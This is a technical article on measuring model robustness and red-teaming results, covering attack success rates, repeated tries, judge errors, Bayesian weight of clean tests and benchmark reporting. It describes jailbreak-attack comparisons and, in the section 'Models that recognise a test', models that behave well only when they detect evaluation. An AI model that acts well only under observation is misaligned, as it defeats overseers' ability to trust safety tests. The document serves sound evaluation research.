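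Suppose the curve predicts 64% accuracy on the shifted set and the model gets 68%. Its effective robustness is +4 percentage points. Another model might get 72% when the curve predicts 74%, so its effective robustness is −2 points. A researcher looking for training methods that improve robustness would be more interested in the first model, but a customer who only cares about correct answers on the shifted pictures should choose the second.

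This correction removes whatever makes the shifted set harder for all the models. If a selection bias lowers every model's accuracy on a new test set, as in much of the drop on ImageNet-v2, the curve falls too and effective robustness hardly changes. Effects that differ between models remain, so a model may beat the curve because its training pictures resembled the shifted set. Another evaluator might also fit a different curve by using different models.

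Missed failures become a problem again when the same correction is used with an attack. If the attack misses 6 points more failures for the new model than for the models on the curve, the apparent gain of 4 points is really a loss of 2. Natural shifts avoid this problem because they involve no search that could miss a harmful change, although wrong labels can still affect some models more than others.

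### Test sets built from a model's failures

Developers who run out of difficult items sometimes use a model to find more. They either remove from an existing set the items the model gets right, or ask people to write new items it gets wrong. Both methods lower that model's score by construction, and they can distort comparisons with other models.

Suppose models A, B and C are tested on the same 1,000 items and each fails 200. B fails 100 of the items that A fails, and C, which comes from the same family as A, fails 160 of them. If a developer keeps only the 200 items that A fails, A scores 0%, C 20% and B 50%. All three scored 80% on the full set, so the new ranking only shows how much their failures overlap with A's.

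*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) measured these effects using 18 language models and four test sets. Bowman and Dahl had raised similar concerns the same year. Phang and colleagues used AFLite, a procedure that trains many simple classifiers on the chosen model's internal features, removes the items that most of them get right, and repeats the process on the rest.

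The filtered tests were much harder. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set. After the strongest model was used to filter the set, no model scored above 45%, and guessing would give about 33%. The models' ranking also depended on which model did the filtering. A model nearly always fell in the ranking, and never rose, when its own pretrained version had filtered the items.

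Some of the instability is probably noise. On the filtered MNLI items, the scores all lay between about 35% and 45%. If 1,000 items remained, each score would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, which is too large to rank 18 models within a 10-point range. The same problem arises with items at $b=4$, when the test is too hard for the models. But noise alone should not push models down specifically when their own family did the filtering, so there is also a bias.

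Filtering with stronger models also left more items whose labels human annotators had disagreed on. Some of these items may be difficult or ambiguous rather than mislabeled, but scoring them against a single correct answer works poorly.

The results were similar for tests that people had written against a model. In the second and third rounds of ANLI, a test of the same task as MNLI, the writers tried to fool RoBERTa-Large. Most other models scored about as well as guessing, but RoBERTa-Large scored clearly lower. AdvGLUE may put models related to BERT and RoBERTa at a similar disadvantage, because most of its sentences had to fool stand-in models based on those two.

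There is still a good case for building such sets. When every strong model scores above 90% on a test, random sampling mostly produces more items that they all pass, and searching for failures finds informative items with less effort. Phang and colleagues found that stronger models still tended to do better on the filtered versions of two multiple-choice tests, where scores had not fallen towards chance. They consider the approach viable and suggest filtering with several different models, which should reduce the bias against any one model family but would not fix the disputed labels. They also advise against using the filtering model's own score to show how hard a set is.

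### Grading benchmarks by how well they separate models

More recent work tries to find informative items without aiming at one model's failures. The method of Hofmann and colleagues, Fluid Benchmarking, fits a two-parameter model to existing results and then chooses questions for each new language model one at a time. It always picks the question with the highest Fisher information at the current estimate of $\theta$,

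$$I(\theta)=a^2P(1-P).$$

A question gives the most information about a model's ability when its difficulty equals that ability. The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one over the square root of the total information from all questions. For a model at $\theta=0$, 100 questions with discrimination $a=2$ and difficulty $b=0.5$ give a standard error of about 0.11. With $b=4$ it is about 2.7, which makes the estimate nearly useless.

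Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on copies of six language models saved at different stages of training. To check validity, they used each score to predict a model's rank on another benchmark for the same ability, and recorded the average distance between the predicted and true ranks. They also measured how much scores jumped between successive copies, relative to the overall progress. Lower is better in every column.

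| Method | Rank distance, 10 questions | Rank distance, 500 questions | Variation, 10 questions | Variation, 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on random questions | 20.0 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 10.2 |
| Estimated ability, random questions | 14.1 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 10.9 |
| Fluid Benchmarking | 10.1 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 4.9 |

Estimating ability instead of accuracy brought most of the gain in predicting ranks. Choosing questions to suit the model did more to reduce the variation, especially with 500 questions. A set of 1,848 deliberately hard questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had a rank distance of 14.5, compared with 8.3 for Fluid Benchmarking with the same number of questions.

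HellaSwag shows that a test can lose discrimination. It was among the best benchmarks at separating strong models in 2021, but Hofmann and colleagues found that OLMo2-7B's accuracy on it stopped rising clearly in the last 30% of training. The model's estimated ability on the same benchmark kept rising, so the questions still contained information that plain accuracy no longer showed. Fluid Benchmarking also has an upper limit. If none of the original models solved certain questions, the method gives those questions the same maximum difficulty and can't use them to separate stronger models until someone refits the scale.

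*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies this way of choosing questions to safety benchmarks. The difficulty estimates still come from earlier models, so a new defence that blocks one type of attack could pass supposedly hard items without being more robust in general.

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) grade benchmarks by their signal-to-noise ratio in *Signal and Noise*, without an item response model. Signal is the difference between the highest and lowest scores in a group of models, divided by the group's average score. Noise is the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few saved copies, divided by the average of those scores. If a group's scores range from 40% to 60% and average 50%, the signal is 0.4. If a model's last few copies average 50% with a standard deviation of 1 point, the noise is 0.02 and the signal-to-noise ratio is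 20.

One study examined which benchmarks let developers predict the ranking of large models from small ones. It used models of several sizes that other researchers had trained on 25 collections of data, and measured the share of pairs of collections that the small models ranked in the same order as the large ones. Across benchmarks, this share correlated at 0.79 with the signal-to-noise ratio, but only weakly with signal or noise alone.

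Adding questions did not always help. The 16 MMLU subjects with the highest ratios had a higher overall ratio than the full test, and using only those subjects improved the predictions by 2.6%. Changing how the questions were scored could help much more. On Minerva MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the researchers replaced the share of exactly correct answers with a measure of the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. The ratio rose from 1.9 to 88.6, and the share of correct predictions rose from 51% to 90%. The small models rarely solved the problems, so counting only exact answers gave very little information about those models.

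Heineman and colleagues measured only noise from training, and their results concern the choice of training data for language models. In a robustness test, an attack's random starting points would add a different kind of noise. Low noise and a wide spread of scores don't show that a test ranks models by the right property. Under the transferred attacks on ImageNet, the scores of five versions of one network spanned 44 points, yet the undefended version ranked first.

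## Attack success rates and clean results in red teaming

Red teaming means probing a system for undesirable behaviour, for example trying to get harmful answers from a language model. Researchers usually summarise the result as an attack success rate. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 66 report such a rate and 23 do not define harm.

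Researchers with a new attack cite a high attack success rate as evidence that the attack is strong, and developers cite a low rate as evidence that their system is safe. But a rate of 65% could come from a strong attack on a fairly robust system or from a weak attack on a fragile one. Image classifiers have the same problem, but it is worse for language models because the same request can get a different answer on each try.

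### What the rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues, who all work at Microsoft, argue that an attack success rate is only an estimate, and that researchers often don't say what it estimates. Its target is the probability that an attack succeeds, which depends on three choices:

- The success criteria $s$ determine which answers count as undesirable, such as those that break a company's policy.
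- The goal distribution $\mathcal{D}$ determines which harmful requests matter and how often each one comes up.
- The conditions cover the attacker's access and resources, the number of tries and the system's settings.

With one try per request, the target is

$$\alpha=\Pr_{P\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[s(R,P)=1\right],$$

where $P$ is a harmful request and $R$ is the system's answer when the attacker makes that request. An experiment replaces $\mathcal{D}$ with a list of requests and $s$ with a judge.

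According to Chouldechova and colleagues, two rates can be compared only if their targets are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each rate measures its own target accurately (measurement validity).

A published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B fails the test of coherence. One attack succeeded 89% of the time and the other 31%, and the researchers concluded that the first was more effective. But the first attack had 392 answers to each request to choose from, while the other had one. If every answer had just a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 independent answers would succeed 98% of the time. The first attack may still be better, but these two rates can't show that, just as two-year survival on one drug can't be compared with three-year survival on another.

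An attack success rate can be an invalid measure of safety when the requests don't clearly ask for something the policy prohibits. One study reported that attacks using ten requests about political activities, which OpenAI's policy restricted, succeeded over 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the requests with the policy and found that complying would clearly break it in only one case. Seven requests were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Several only asked whether the model was able to do something. A helpful answer to an acceptable request is wrongly counted as a failure, so the high rate is poor evidence that the models were unsafe.

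### Repeated tries

Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of success on each independent try. The chance of at least one success in ten tries is

$$1-(1-0.1)^{10}\approx 0.65.$$

Allowing ten tries instead of one raises the success rate from 10% to 65%, although neither the system nor the attack has changed. If a paper reports 65% for a new attack given ten tries and 10% for an old attack given one, the two attacks may be equally good.

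Changing the number of tries can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. Nguyen and colleagues tested two attacks on Vicuna, a small open model. The first succeeded on 32% of requests with one answer per request, and the second on 64% with up to 25. When both had at most five answers, the first succeeded on 66% and the second on 16%. The second attack also ran one search instead of five separate ones, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

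An average success rate of 10% per try doesn't always become a 65% chance of at least one success over ten tries, because some requests may be much easier to exploit than others. The average chance per try is 10% in every row of the table.

| Chance of success per try | At least one success in ten tries | Success on all ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| 10% for every request | 65% | Almost 0% |
| 20% for half the requests, 0% for the rest | 45% | Almost 0% |
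| 100% for a tenth of the requests, 0% for the rest | 10% | 10% |

Most studies with repeated tries count a request as a success if any try works, as in the middle column. This method suits a claim about attackers who can retry freely and need only one harmful answer. *The Great Pretender* (2026) instead counts a request as a success only if every try works, which measures how reliable an attack is. More tries raise the first rate and lower the second.

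Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the spread of chances across requests to predict the effect of more tries, in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They assume that the chances follow a beta distribution. If $\mathrm{ASR}_n$ is the share of requests with at least one success in $n$ tries, then for a larger number $N$,

$$\mathrm{ASR}_N\approx 1-(1-\mathrm{ASR}_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\gamma}.$$

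The exponent $\gamma$ is smaller when more requests have a near-zero chance of success on each try. Two attacks with different exponents can therefore tie at one budget and differ at another. If both reach 50% after 100 tries, the rate after 1,000 tries would be about 75% with $\gamma=0.3$ and about 60% with $\gamma=0.1$. In one of the experiments, an attack on GPT-4.1-mini had a lower success rate than another after one try but a higher one after 15 tries.

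Feng and colleagues used 100 tries per request to predict attack success rates at 1,000 tries. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points according to their abstract, or 1.25 according to their introduction. A simpler method was off by 12.04 points. The prediction holds only for the same attack, system, judge and kind of request.

An attack that gets many tries should also be compared with a baseline that gets many tries. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study that gave each of 17 attacks about 50 tries but made each plain request only once. On Llama 2 7B, the plain requests succeeded 31% of the time and the best attack 88%. When they repeated the plain requests 50 times, with settings that made the answers more varied, 83% succeeded at least once. They used a different judge, so the 83% and the 88% aren't strictly comparable, but the best attack's lead over plain requests may be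 much smaller than the 57 points in the original study.

### Errors by the judge

A judge can overlook a harmful answer, which is a missed failure, or flag a harmless one, which is a false failure. If it recognises a share $t$ of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share $u$ of the harmless ones, the expected success rate with one try per request is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}]=t\,\alpha+u\,(1-\alpha).$$

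Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems are equally safe and the judge is equally accurate on both, yet the attack success rates differ by 14 points.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Harmful answers the judge recognises | 76% | 90% |
| Harmless answers the judge flags | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected attack success rate | 46% | 60% |

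If both error rates are known, one can solve the equation for the true rate:

$$\alpha=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}]-u}{t-u}.$$

For system B this gives $(0.60-0.30)/(0.90-0.30)=0.5$, which matches its true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) makes this kind of correction by estimating the judge's error rates from a set of human-labelled answers. For red teaming, the labelled answers would have to come from each system and each attack separately, because applying system A's error rates to system B would put B's true rate at 73% instead of 50%.

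Real judges make different mistakes on different systems. Wan and colleagues gave eight judges the same answers from Llama 2 and Llama 3, with 520 answers per model for the attack below. One of the researchers also labelled these answers by hand.

| Who judged the answers | Success rate on Llama 2 | Success rate on Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |
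| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% |

Llama 3 looks safer according to the HarmBench classifier and less safe according to OpenAI Moderation, while the human labels show little difference. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks on Llama 3, mostly requests for misinformation. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 Llama 3 answers that the annotator considered harmless, and 32 of these were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. Only the OpenAI Moderation gap was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and it came largely from these flagged refusals. Wan and colleagues treat the human labels as a reference point rather than the truth because they come from one person.

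Even with the same judge, the attack success rate depends on the score cutoff. When one judge scored the answers from 1 to 5, the success rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 or more counted as successes and 1.3% if only 5s did.

Repeated tries make false successes more common. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, a request with 100 harmless answers has a 63% chance of counting as a success. This may have affected Nguyen and colleagues' experiment with 100 answers to each unaltered request. Half the requests counted as successes with Qwen3 as the judge, 80% with the trained classifier, and all of them with the phrase list. An informal check by hand gave about 42%.

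In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), human labellers checked 6,642 answers that a judge had flagged as harmful. They considered 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless, so only about 22% of the flags were right. (The paper swaps the two percentages, but its other figures support these counts.) Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced subset. That result may not hold for all answers, because people labelled only those the first judge had flagged, which probably include many of the hardest cases. The labels also don't cover harmful answers that the first judge missed.

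In one comparison of attacks from the same paper, an attack that relies on many tries had the highest success rate, but it had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged answers that were really harmful. That correction may be too severe when a request has several flagged answers, since the attack worked if even one of them is harmful. But it shows that an attack can get a high rate by finding answers that the judge wrongly flags as harmful.

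### The weight of a clean result

Sometimes testers find no failures. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much such a result should change one's beliefs. The paper is a single-author preprint from APIsec Research Labs, a company's research group. Kaur calls the mathematics elementary and claims no novelty for it, so readers can check the formulas. The conclusions about actual test suites depend on assumed harm rates.

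Suppose a system has either an elevated risk ($H_1$) or an acceptable one ($H_0$). A test procedure produces a harmful answer with probability $q_1$ per trial if the risk is elevated and $q_0$ if it is acceptable. The chance that a single trial is clean is $1-q_1$ in the first case and $1-q_0$ in the second. If the $n$ trials are independent, the chances that all are clean are $(1-q_1)^n$ and $(1-q_0)^n$. Their ratio is the likelihood ratio,

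$$\Lambda_0=\left[\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right]^n.$$

By Bayes' rule, the odds of elevated risk after the test equal the odds before it times this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence of acceptable risk.

Nguyen and colleagues took their 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, which has 520. If the harm rate is 0.1% under elevated risk and 0.05% under acceptable risk, the chance of a clean result on all 520 is 59% in the first case and 77% in the second. The ratio of these chances is 0.77, so a clean result is almost no evidence against elevated risk. Someone who thought the two cases equally likely should lower the probability of elevated risk only from 50% to 44%.

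Kaur measures evidence in bits, where one bit halves the odds. The table compares this test with invented procedures that succeed much more often.

| Test | $q_1$ | $q_0$ | Likelihood ratio of a clean result | Evidence | Probability of elevated risk, starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 520 prompts | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.77 | 0.38 bits | 44% |
| One trial | 90% | 90% | 1 | 0 bits | 50% |
| One trial | 90% | 85% | 0.67 | 0.58 bits | 40% |
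| One trial | 90% | 10% | 0.11 | 3.17 bits | 10% |

All three single-trial procedures have a 90% success rate on unsafe systems. The one that succeeds just as often on safe systems gives no evidence when it fails, because failure is equally likely whether the system is safe or unsafe. One clean trial of the procedure that rarely succeeds on safe systems gives as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts at the rates in the top row. An attack's success rate alone therefore doesn't show how good a test it is. That depends on how well the attack discriminates between safe and unsafe systems, as with the discrimination of items in item response theory.

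Testers can estimate $q_1$ by running the procedure on a reference model known to have the problem, much as evaluators check an attack against planted faults. Estimating $q_0$ is harder because it requires a model known to be acceptable. If testers can only put an upper limit on $q_0$, they can use that limit to get a cautious estimate of the evidence.

Kaur defines an evaluation's evidential ceiling as the largest factor by which one result can change the odds within a fixed testing budget. For evidence of safety, testers reach the ceiling by running every trial they can afford and finding no failures. To lower the odds of elevated risk to a fraction $\tau$ of their earlier value, they need

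$$n\ge\frac{\ln\tau}{\ln\left[(1-q_1)/(1-q_0)\right]}$$

clean trials.

| Elevated and acceptable harm rates | Clean prompts needed to halve the odds | Clean prompts needed to cut them to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 138 | 458 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1,386 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 13,862 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% and 0.0005% | 138,629 | 460,514 |

Even if testers run 100,000 prompts, a clean result doesn't halve the odds that the model is vulnerable at the lowest attack success rates. At the highest rates, a clean result on AdvBench's 520 prompts cuts those odds to less than a tenth of their previous value. Kaur therefore rejects the view that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless, but argues that developers should rely on other kinds of evidence for very rare harms.

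The preprint also claims that, at the highest rates, a clean result on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one observed failure. Both results favour acceptable risk. A single failure does so because one would expect about five failures at a harm rate of 1% and between two and three at 0.5%. At rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, a single failure instead favours elevated risk, with a ratio of 1.54.

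### An audit of eight test suites

Kaur used these methods to audit eight published suites, taking only the number of prompts from each and assuming harm rates based on published estimates. The audit therefore covers the suites' sizes, not the quality of their prompts.

If one model's harm rate is 1% and another's is 0.5%, the chance of detecting the difference ranges from 14.9% for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59.3% for SafetyBench, with 2,100. It is 18.7% for HarmBench and 22.6% for AdvBench. An 80% chance would require about 3,679 prompts for each model. However, the 250 XSTest prompts are safe requests that test whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions, so neither measures how often a model gives harmful answers.

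The audit also calculates how often an unsafe model would pass without any failures. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% would pass AdvBench 59.4% of the time, and testers would need about 3,000 prompts to bring that below 5%. At a harm rate of 1%, they would need only 299 prompts, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many.

A clean result gives an upper limit on the harm rate even when it hardly changes the odds. With no failures in 520 independent trials, the 95% upper limit is 0.57%. A system with a harm rate at that limit would still give about 5,700 harmful answers per million similar requests.

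Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to learn more from a clean test in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Instead of recording only whether each query fails once, they estimate its probability of producing the unwanted behaviour. If $p_i$ is this probability for query $i$, the chance of at least one failure in $n$ queries is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten riskiest queries in the test, on a suitable logarithmic scale, and extend it to predict how risky the worst queries in a larger set will be. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk in 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method assumes that the test queries and the later ones come from the same source. Because the line is fitted to only ten points, a few unusual queries can change the forecast considerably.

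### When trials are not independent

Kaur's figures treat every prompt as a separate trial, but benchmark writers often produce many prompts from a few templates. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others too. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by

$$1+(m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the average number of prompts in a group and $\rho$ is the correlation between answers within it. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts would be worth about 274 independent ones. With groups of 25, they would be worth about 153. Kaur describes this as a rough correction, but any positive correlation makes a clean result more likely for an unsafe model.

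When a tester bases each attempt on the last, the whole campaign counts as one trial, even if it includes a hundred attempts. An independent repetition starts again with another tester or a fresh random start, and carries nothing over. Counting the hundred attempts separately would make a clean result look like a hundred times as much evidence as it is.

The unit also matters when testers sample several answers to each prompt. Anthropic sampled five answers from Claude 2 for each of 328 prompts, or 1,640 in all, and reported that 4 prompts led to at least one answer judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That is a failure rate of about 1.2% per prompt. Users receive individual answers, but the rate per answer can't be calculated because the report doesn't give the number of harmful answers.

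### Models that recognise a test

A clean result is also weaker evidence if the model behaves differently when it recognises that someone is testing it. Kaur points out that the value of $q_1$ measured on a reference model would then be too high for the model under test. Suppose $q_1$ is 90% on the reference model and $q_0$ is 10%. If the model under test recognises half the trials as tests and behaves well on those, its $q_1$ is 45%, and a clean trial provides 0.71 bits of evidence instead of 3.17.

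More trials may not help, because a model that recognises the test could behave well throughout. If an unsafe model has a 20% chance of doing this, the chance of a clean result under elevated risk is at least 20%, however many prompts the testers use. The likelihood ratio therefore can't fall below 0.2, and a clean result can't lower a 50% probability of elevated risk below about 17%.

### Red teaming as a search for failures

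Many red teams don't need a success rate, because they want to find problems that developers can fix before release. They have good reason to use their best attacks, concentrate on whatever looks promising and try as often as they can. These choices make the search more effective, though they would make a success rate hard to compare with anyone else's. Chouldechova and colleagues exclude such work from their criticism, describing it as a kind of "existence proof" that can also reveal problems nobody had thought to look for.

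One confirmed failure shows that a system can produce a particular harmful output, and no clean result can rule that out. Kaur calculates that a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the system is capable of it by $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the probability that the procedure would wrongly report such a failure. A false-report rate of 1% gives a factor of 100. This assumes that the procedure always finds the failure in a capable system. If it finds the failure half the time, the factor is 50, which is still strong evidence. Somebody must check that the output is harmful, but checking a few answers by hand is much easier than measuring a judge's errors across thousands.

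A red-teaming search gives little information about how common a problem is or which of two systems is safer. If ten testers find twelve problems in one system and two testers find five in another, the difference may come entirely from the testers' time and skill. A developer who cites a search that found nothing as evidence of safety has to show that the testers would probably have found a problem if there had been one.

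## How an evaluation suite can report the two separately

An evaluation suite can report on the test and the model in two separate parts. The test part shows how well the inputs, the attack and the failure rule support a stated claim, and the model part gives the model's results. The table combines checks that researchers already use, though rarely all together.

| Field | What evaluators record | Error it guards against | Repeat for each new model? |
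|---|---|---|---|
| Test: claim | Which models the claim covers, and what it says about them | Using a score to answer a question the test doesn't fit | No, but check that the model belongs to the class |
| Test: allowed changes | Types and limits of change, and the attacker's access | Comparing scores from different limits | No |
| Test: item validity | Share of recorded failures that people confirm | False failures | Only if an attack makes new items or a judge marks the answers |
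| Test: coverage of the claimed range | Number of items for each condition in the claim | Leaving out conditions that matter | No, if the items are fixed |
| Test: known faults | Share of planted failures that the attack finds | Missed failures | Yes |
| Test: discrimination | Scores of fragile and robust reference models | A test that nearly every model passes or fails | Only when new models differ greatly from the reference models |
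| Test: trusted range | Scores between which someone has checked the test | Relying on scores near the test's floor or ceiling | Check that the new score lies inside it |
| Model: results | Robust accuracy for each type of change, with a margin | An average that hides a weakness, and sampling error | Yes |
| Model: test version | Exact items, attack, settings and judge | Mistaking a change in the test for a change in the model | Yes |

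Coverage here means coverage of the conditions in the claim, not of neurons. For the claim about road signs in bad weather, evaluators would count the items with each condition separately: fog, snow, rain and glare.

Evaluators need reference models to set the trusted range, and they must know the robustness of these models from other evidence. Small networks that a complete verifier has analysed are one example. A score above that of the strongest reference model may be correct, but nobody has checked the test at that level. An attack that passes the known-fault check on one network may fail it on the next, so evaluators can't rely on a result from an earlier report, though this is the check they will be most tempted to copy.

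### Models F and G under both tests

The invented models F and G are truly robust on 40% and 60% of 1,000 items, respectively. Suppose half the items allow small pixel changes and half allow rotations of up to 15 degrees. For the known-fault check, evaluators modify copies of F and G so that 200 items each have a known harmful change, and the attack must find at least 95% of these changes. They also test a fragile reference model with a verified robust accuracy of 5% and a strong one with 70%.

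| Test part | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | One of F and G is more robust | Same |
| Allowed changes | Up to 8 pixel steps out of 255, or up to 15 degrees of rotation | Same |
| Item validity | People check 100 failures per model and confirm all of them | Same |
| Coverage | 500 items for each type of change, all daylight photographs | Same |
| Planted failures found | F 44%, G 76% (fails) | F 97%, G 98% (passes) |
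| Scores of the reference models | 62% and 78% | 6% and 71% |
| Trusted range | None for comparing models | 6% to 71% |

| Model part | F, Test 1 | G, Test 1 | F, Test 2 | G, Test 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel changes (± 4 points) | 76% | 75% | 30% | 71% |
| Rotations (± 4 points) | 74% | 65% | 54% | 51% |
| All items (± 3 points) | 75% | 70% | 42% | 61% |

Evaluators can't conclude from F's 5-point lead on Test 1 that F is more robust, because the test part shows that the attack found a much smaller share of the planted failures in F than in G. They can still report the two scores as upper limits, though these could be slightly too low. If people check 100 failures and find no false ones, up to about 3% of all the failures could still be false, which would raise each limit by less than a point.

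Dividing the number of failures found by the share of planted failures found gives an estimate of the total, but it is accurate only if the planted failures are about as hard to find as the natural ones. Test 1 found 250 failures of F, and 250/0.44 is about 570. For G, 300/0.76 is about 395. The corrected robust accuracies, 43% and 61%, are close to the truth because this example meets that condition. In a real evaluation nobody would know whether it was met, and a correction that more than doubles the number of failures shouldn't decide a ranking.

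Under Test 2, G leads by 19 points and both scores lie in the trusted range. The lead could still be false if natural failures are harder to find than planted ones. But it would disappear only if the attack had missed 190 extra failures in G, and so had found no more than about 67% of G's failures. The attack found 98% of G's planted failures, so planted failures would have to be much easier to find than natural ones in G but not in F. Evaluators can therefore report that G is probably more robust, and state that this assumes no such difference between the models.

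G's whole lead comes from pixel changes. On rotations, F is 3 points ahead, which is within the sampling error.

The known-fault field also helps interpret results for the retrained version of F, whose score on Test 1 rose to 80%. If the attack now finds 200 natural failures but only 35% of the planted ones, down from 44%, the estimated total of natural failures is still about 570, so the higher score is not evidence that F has improved.

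### Limits and test conditions in current practice

METR and ARC Prize, two organisations that test AI systems, already publish some of these fields. Both measure capability rather than robustness, so they are examples here only of how to report results.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives each model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures and finds where it crosses 50%. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task suite. The notice sets a trusted range, which describes the test and applies to any model, however capable.

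A shortage of long tasks limits what the suite can measure. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 31 of its 228 tasks took people at least 8 hours. If a model solves most of those 31, there is little evidence of its 50% horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. The errors are also largest for the best models. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that correcting for uncertainty in the task lengths could lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though any reduction from zero to 60% is plausible.

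Such errors matter more for some claims than for others. In an independent reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) added the uncertainty in human completion times. The estimated doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The tasks therefore support a claim about the trend much better than a claim about one model's horizon. However, METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, which might bias the trend too, and the reanalysis could not test for this.

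Equal ratios on METR's scale may not be equal steps in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI systems. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian recommends reading time horizons together with plots that show how well the scale works, which would put evidence about the test's adequacy next to the model's score.

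The 16-hour limit applies to the version of the suite METR used in May. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on 20 November 2026, has appendices on task difficulty and time-horizon diagnostics. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. A time horizon measured on the new suite therefore needs its own trusted range.

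ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games a model has to work out without instructions. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, the software that passes information between the game and the model. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. The table gives some scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

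| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from runs that differ in reasoning effort as well as harness. Changing only the harness adds 35.9 points at maximum effort and 45.1 points at high effort. The harnesses also differ in how well they distinguish between models. With the Provider Adapter, all six effort settings scored between 96.7% and 99.9%, so a better model would have almost no room to score higher.

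ARC Prize treats the harnesses as ways to measure two different things: how models compare under the same minimal interface, and how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. It plans to publish both results with clear labels. This seems right, because the harness is part of the test in the first case and part of the system being tested in the second.

Even labelled scores can be quoted without their labels. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, on which Astra's best score was 62.7%. Astra is far ahead either way, but the published comparison exaggerated its lead by 37 points. The earlier model's score also depended heavily on the test conditions. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling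 two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* reported that retaining the model's reasoning and compressing long conversations had tripled its score.

### Documentation schemes, standards and law

Most schemes for documenting benchmarks deal with the test rather than the model. BetterBench, a 2024 framework by Reuel and colleagues, grades a benchmark against 46 good practices covering its life from design to retirement. BenchmarkCards, also from 2024, is a template for describing a benchmark's purpose, data, methods and limitations, but it doesn't grade the benchmark.

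The Agentic Benchmark Checklist (2025) is for tests of models that act through software tools. It covers whether solving a task requires the ability being tested, and whether the scoring marks a task as solved only when the model has solved it. Its developers found a benchmark that counted some empty replies as successes. In a robustness test, those would be missed failures. All three schemes are voluntary proposals from researchers for assessing a benchmark as a whole, so they don't replace a known-fault check on each new model.

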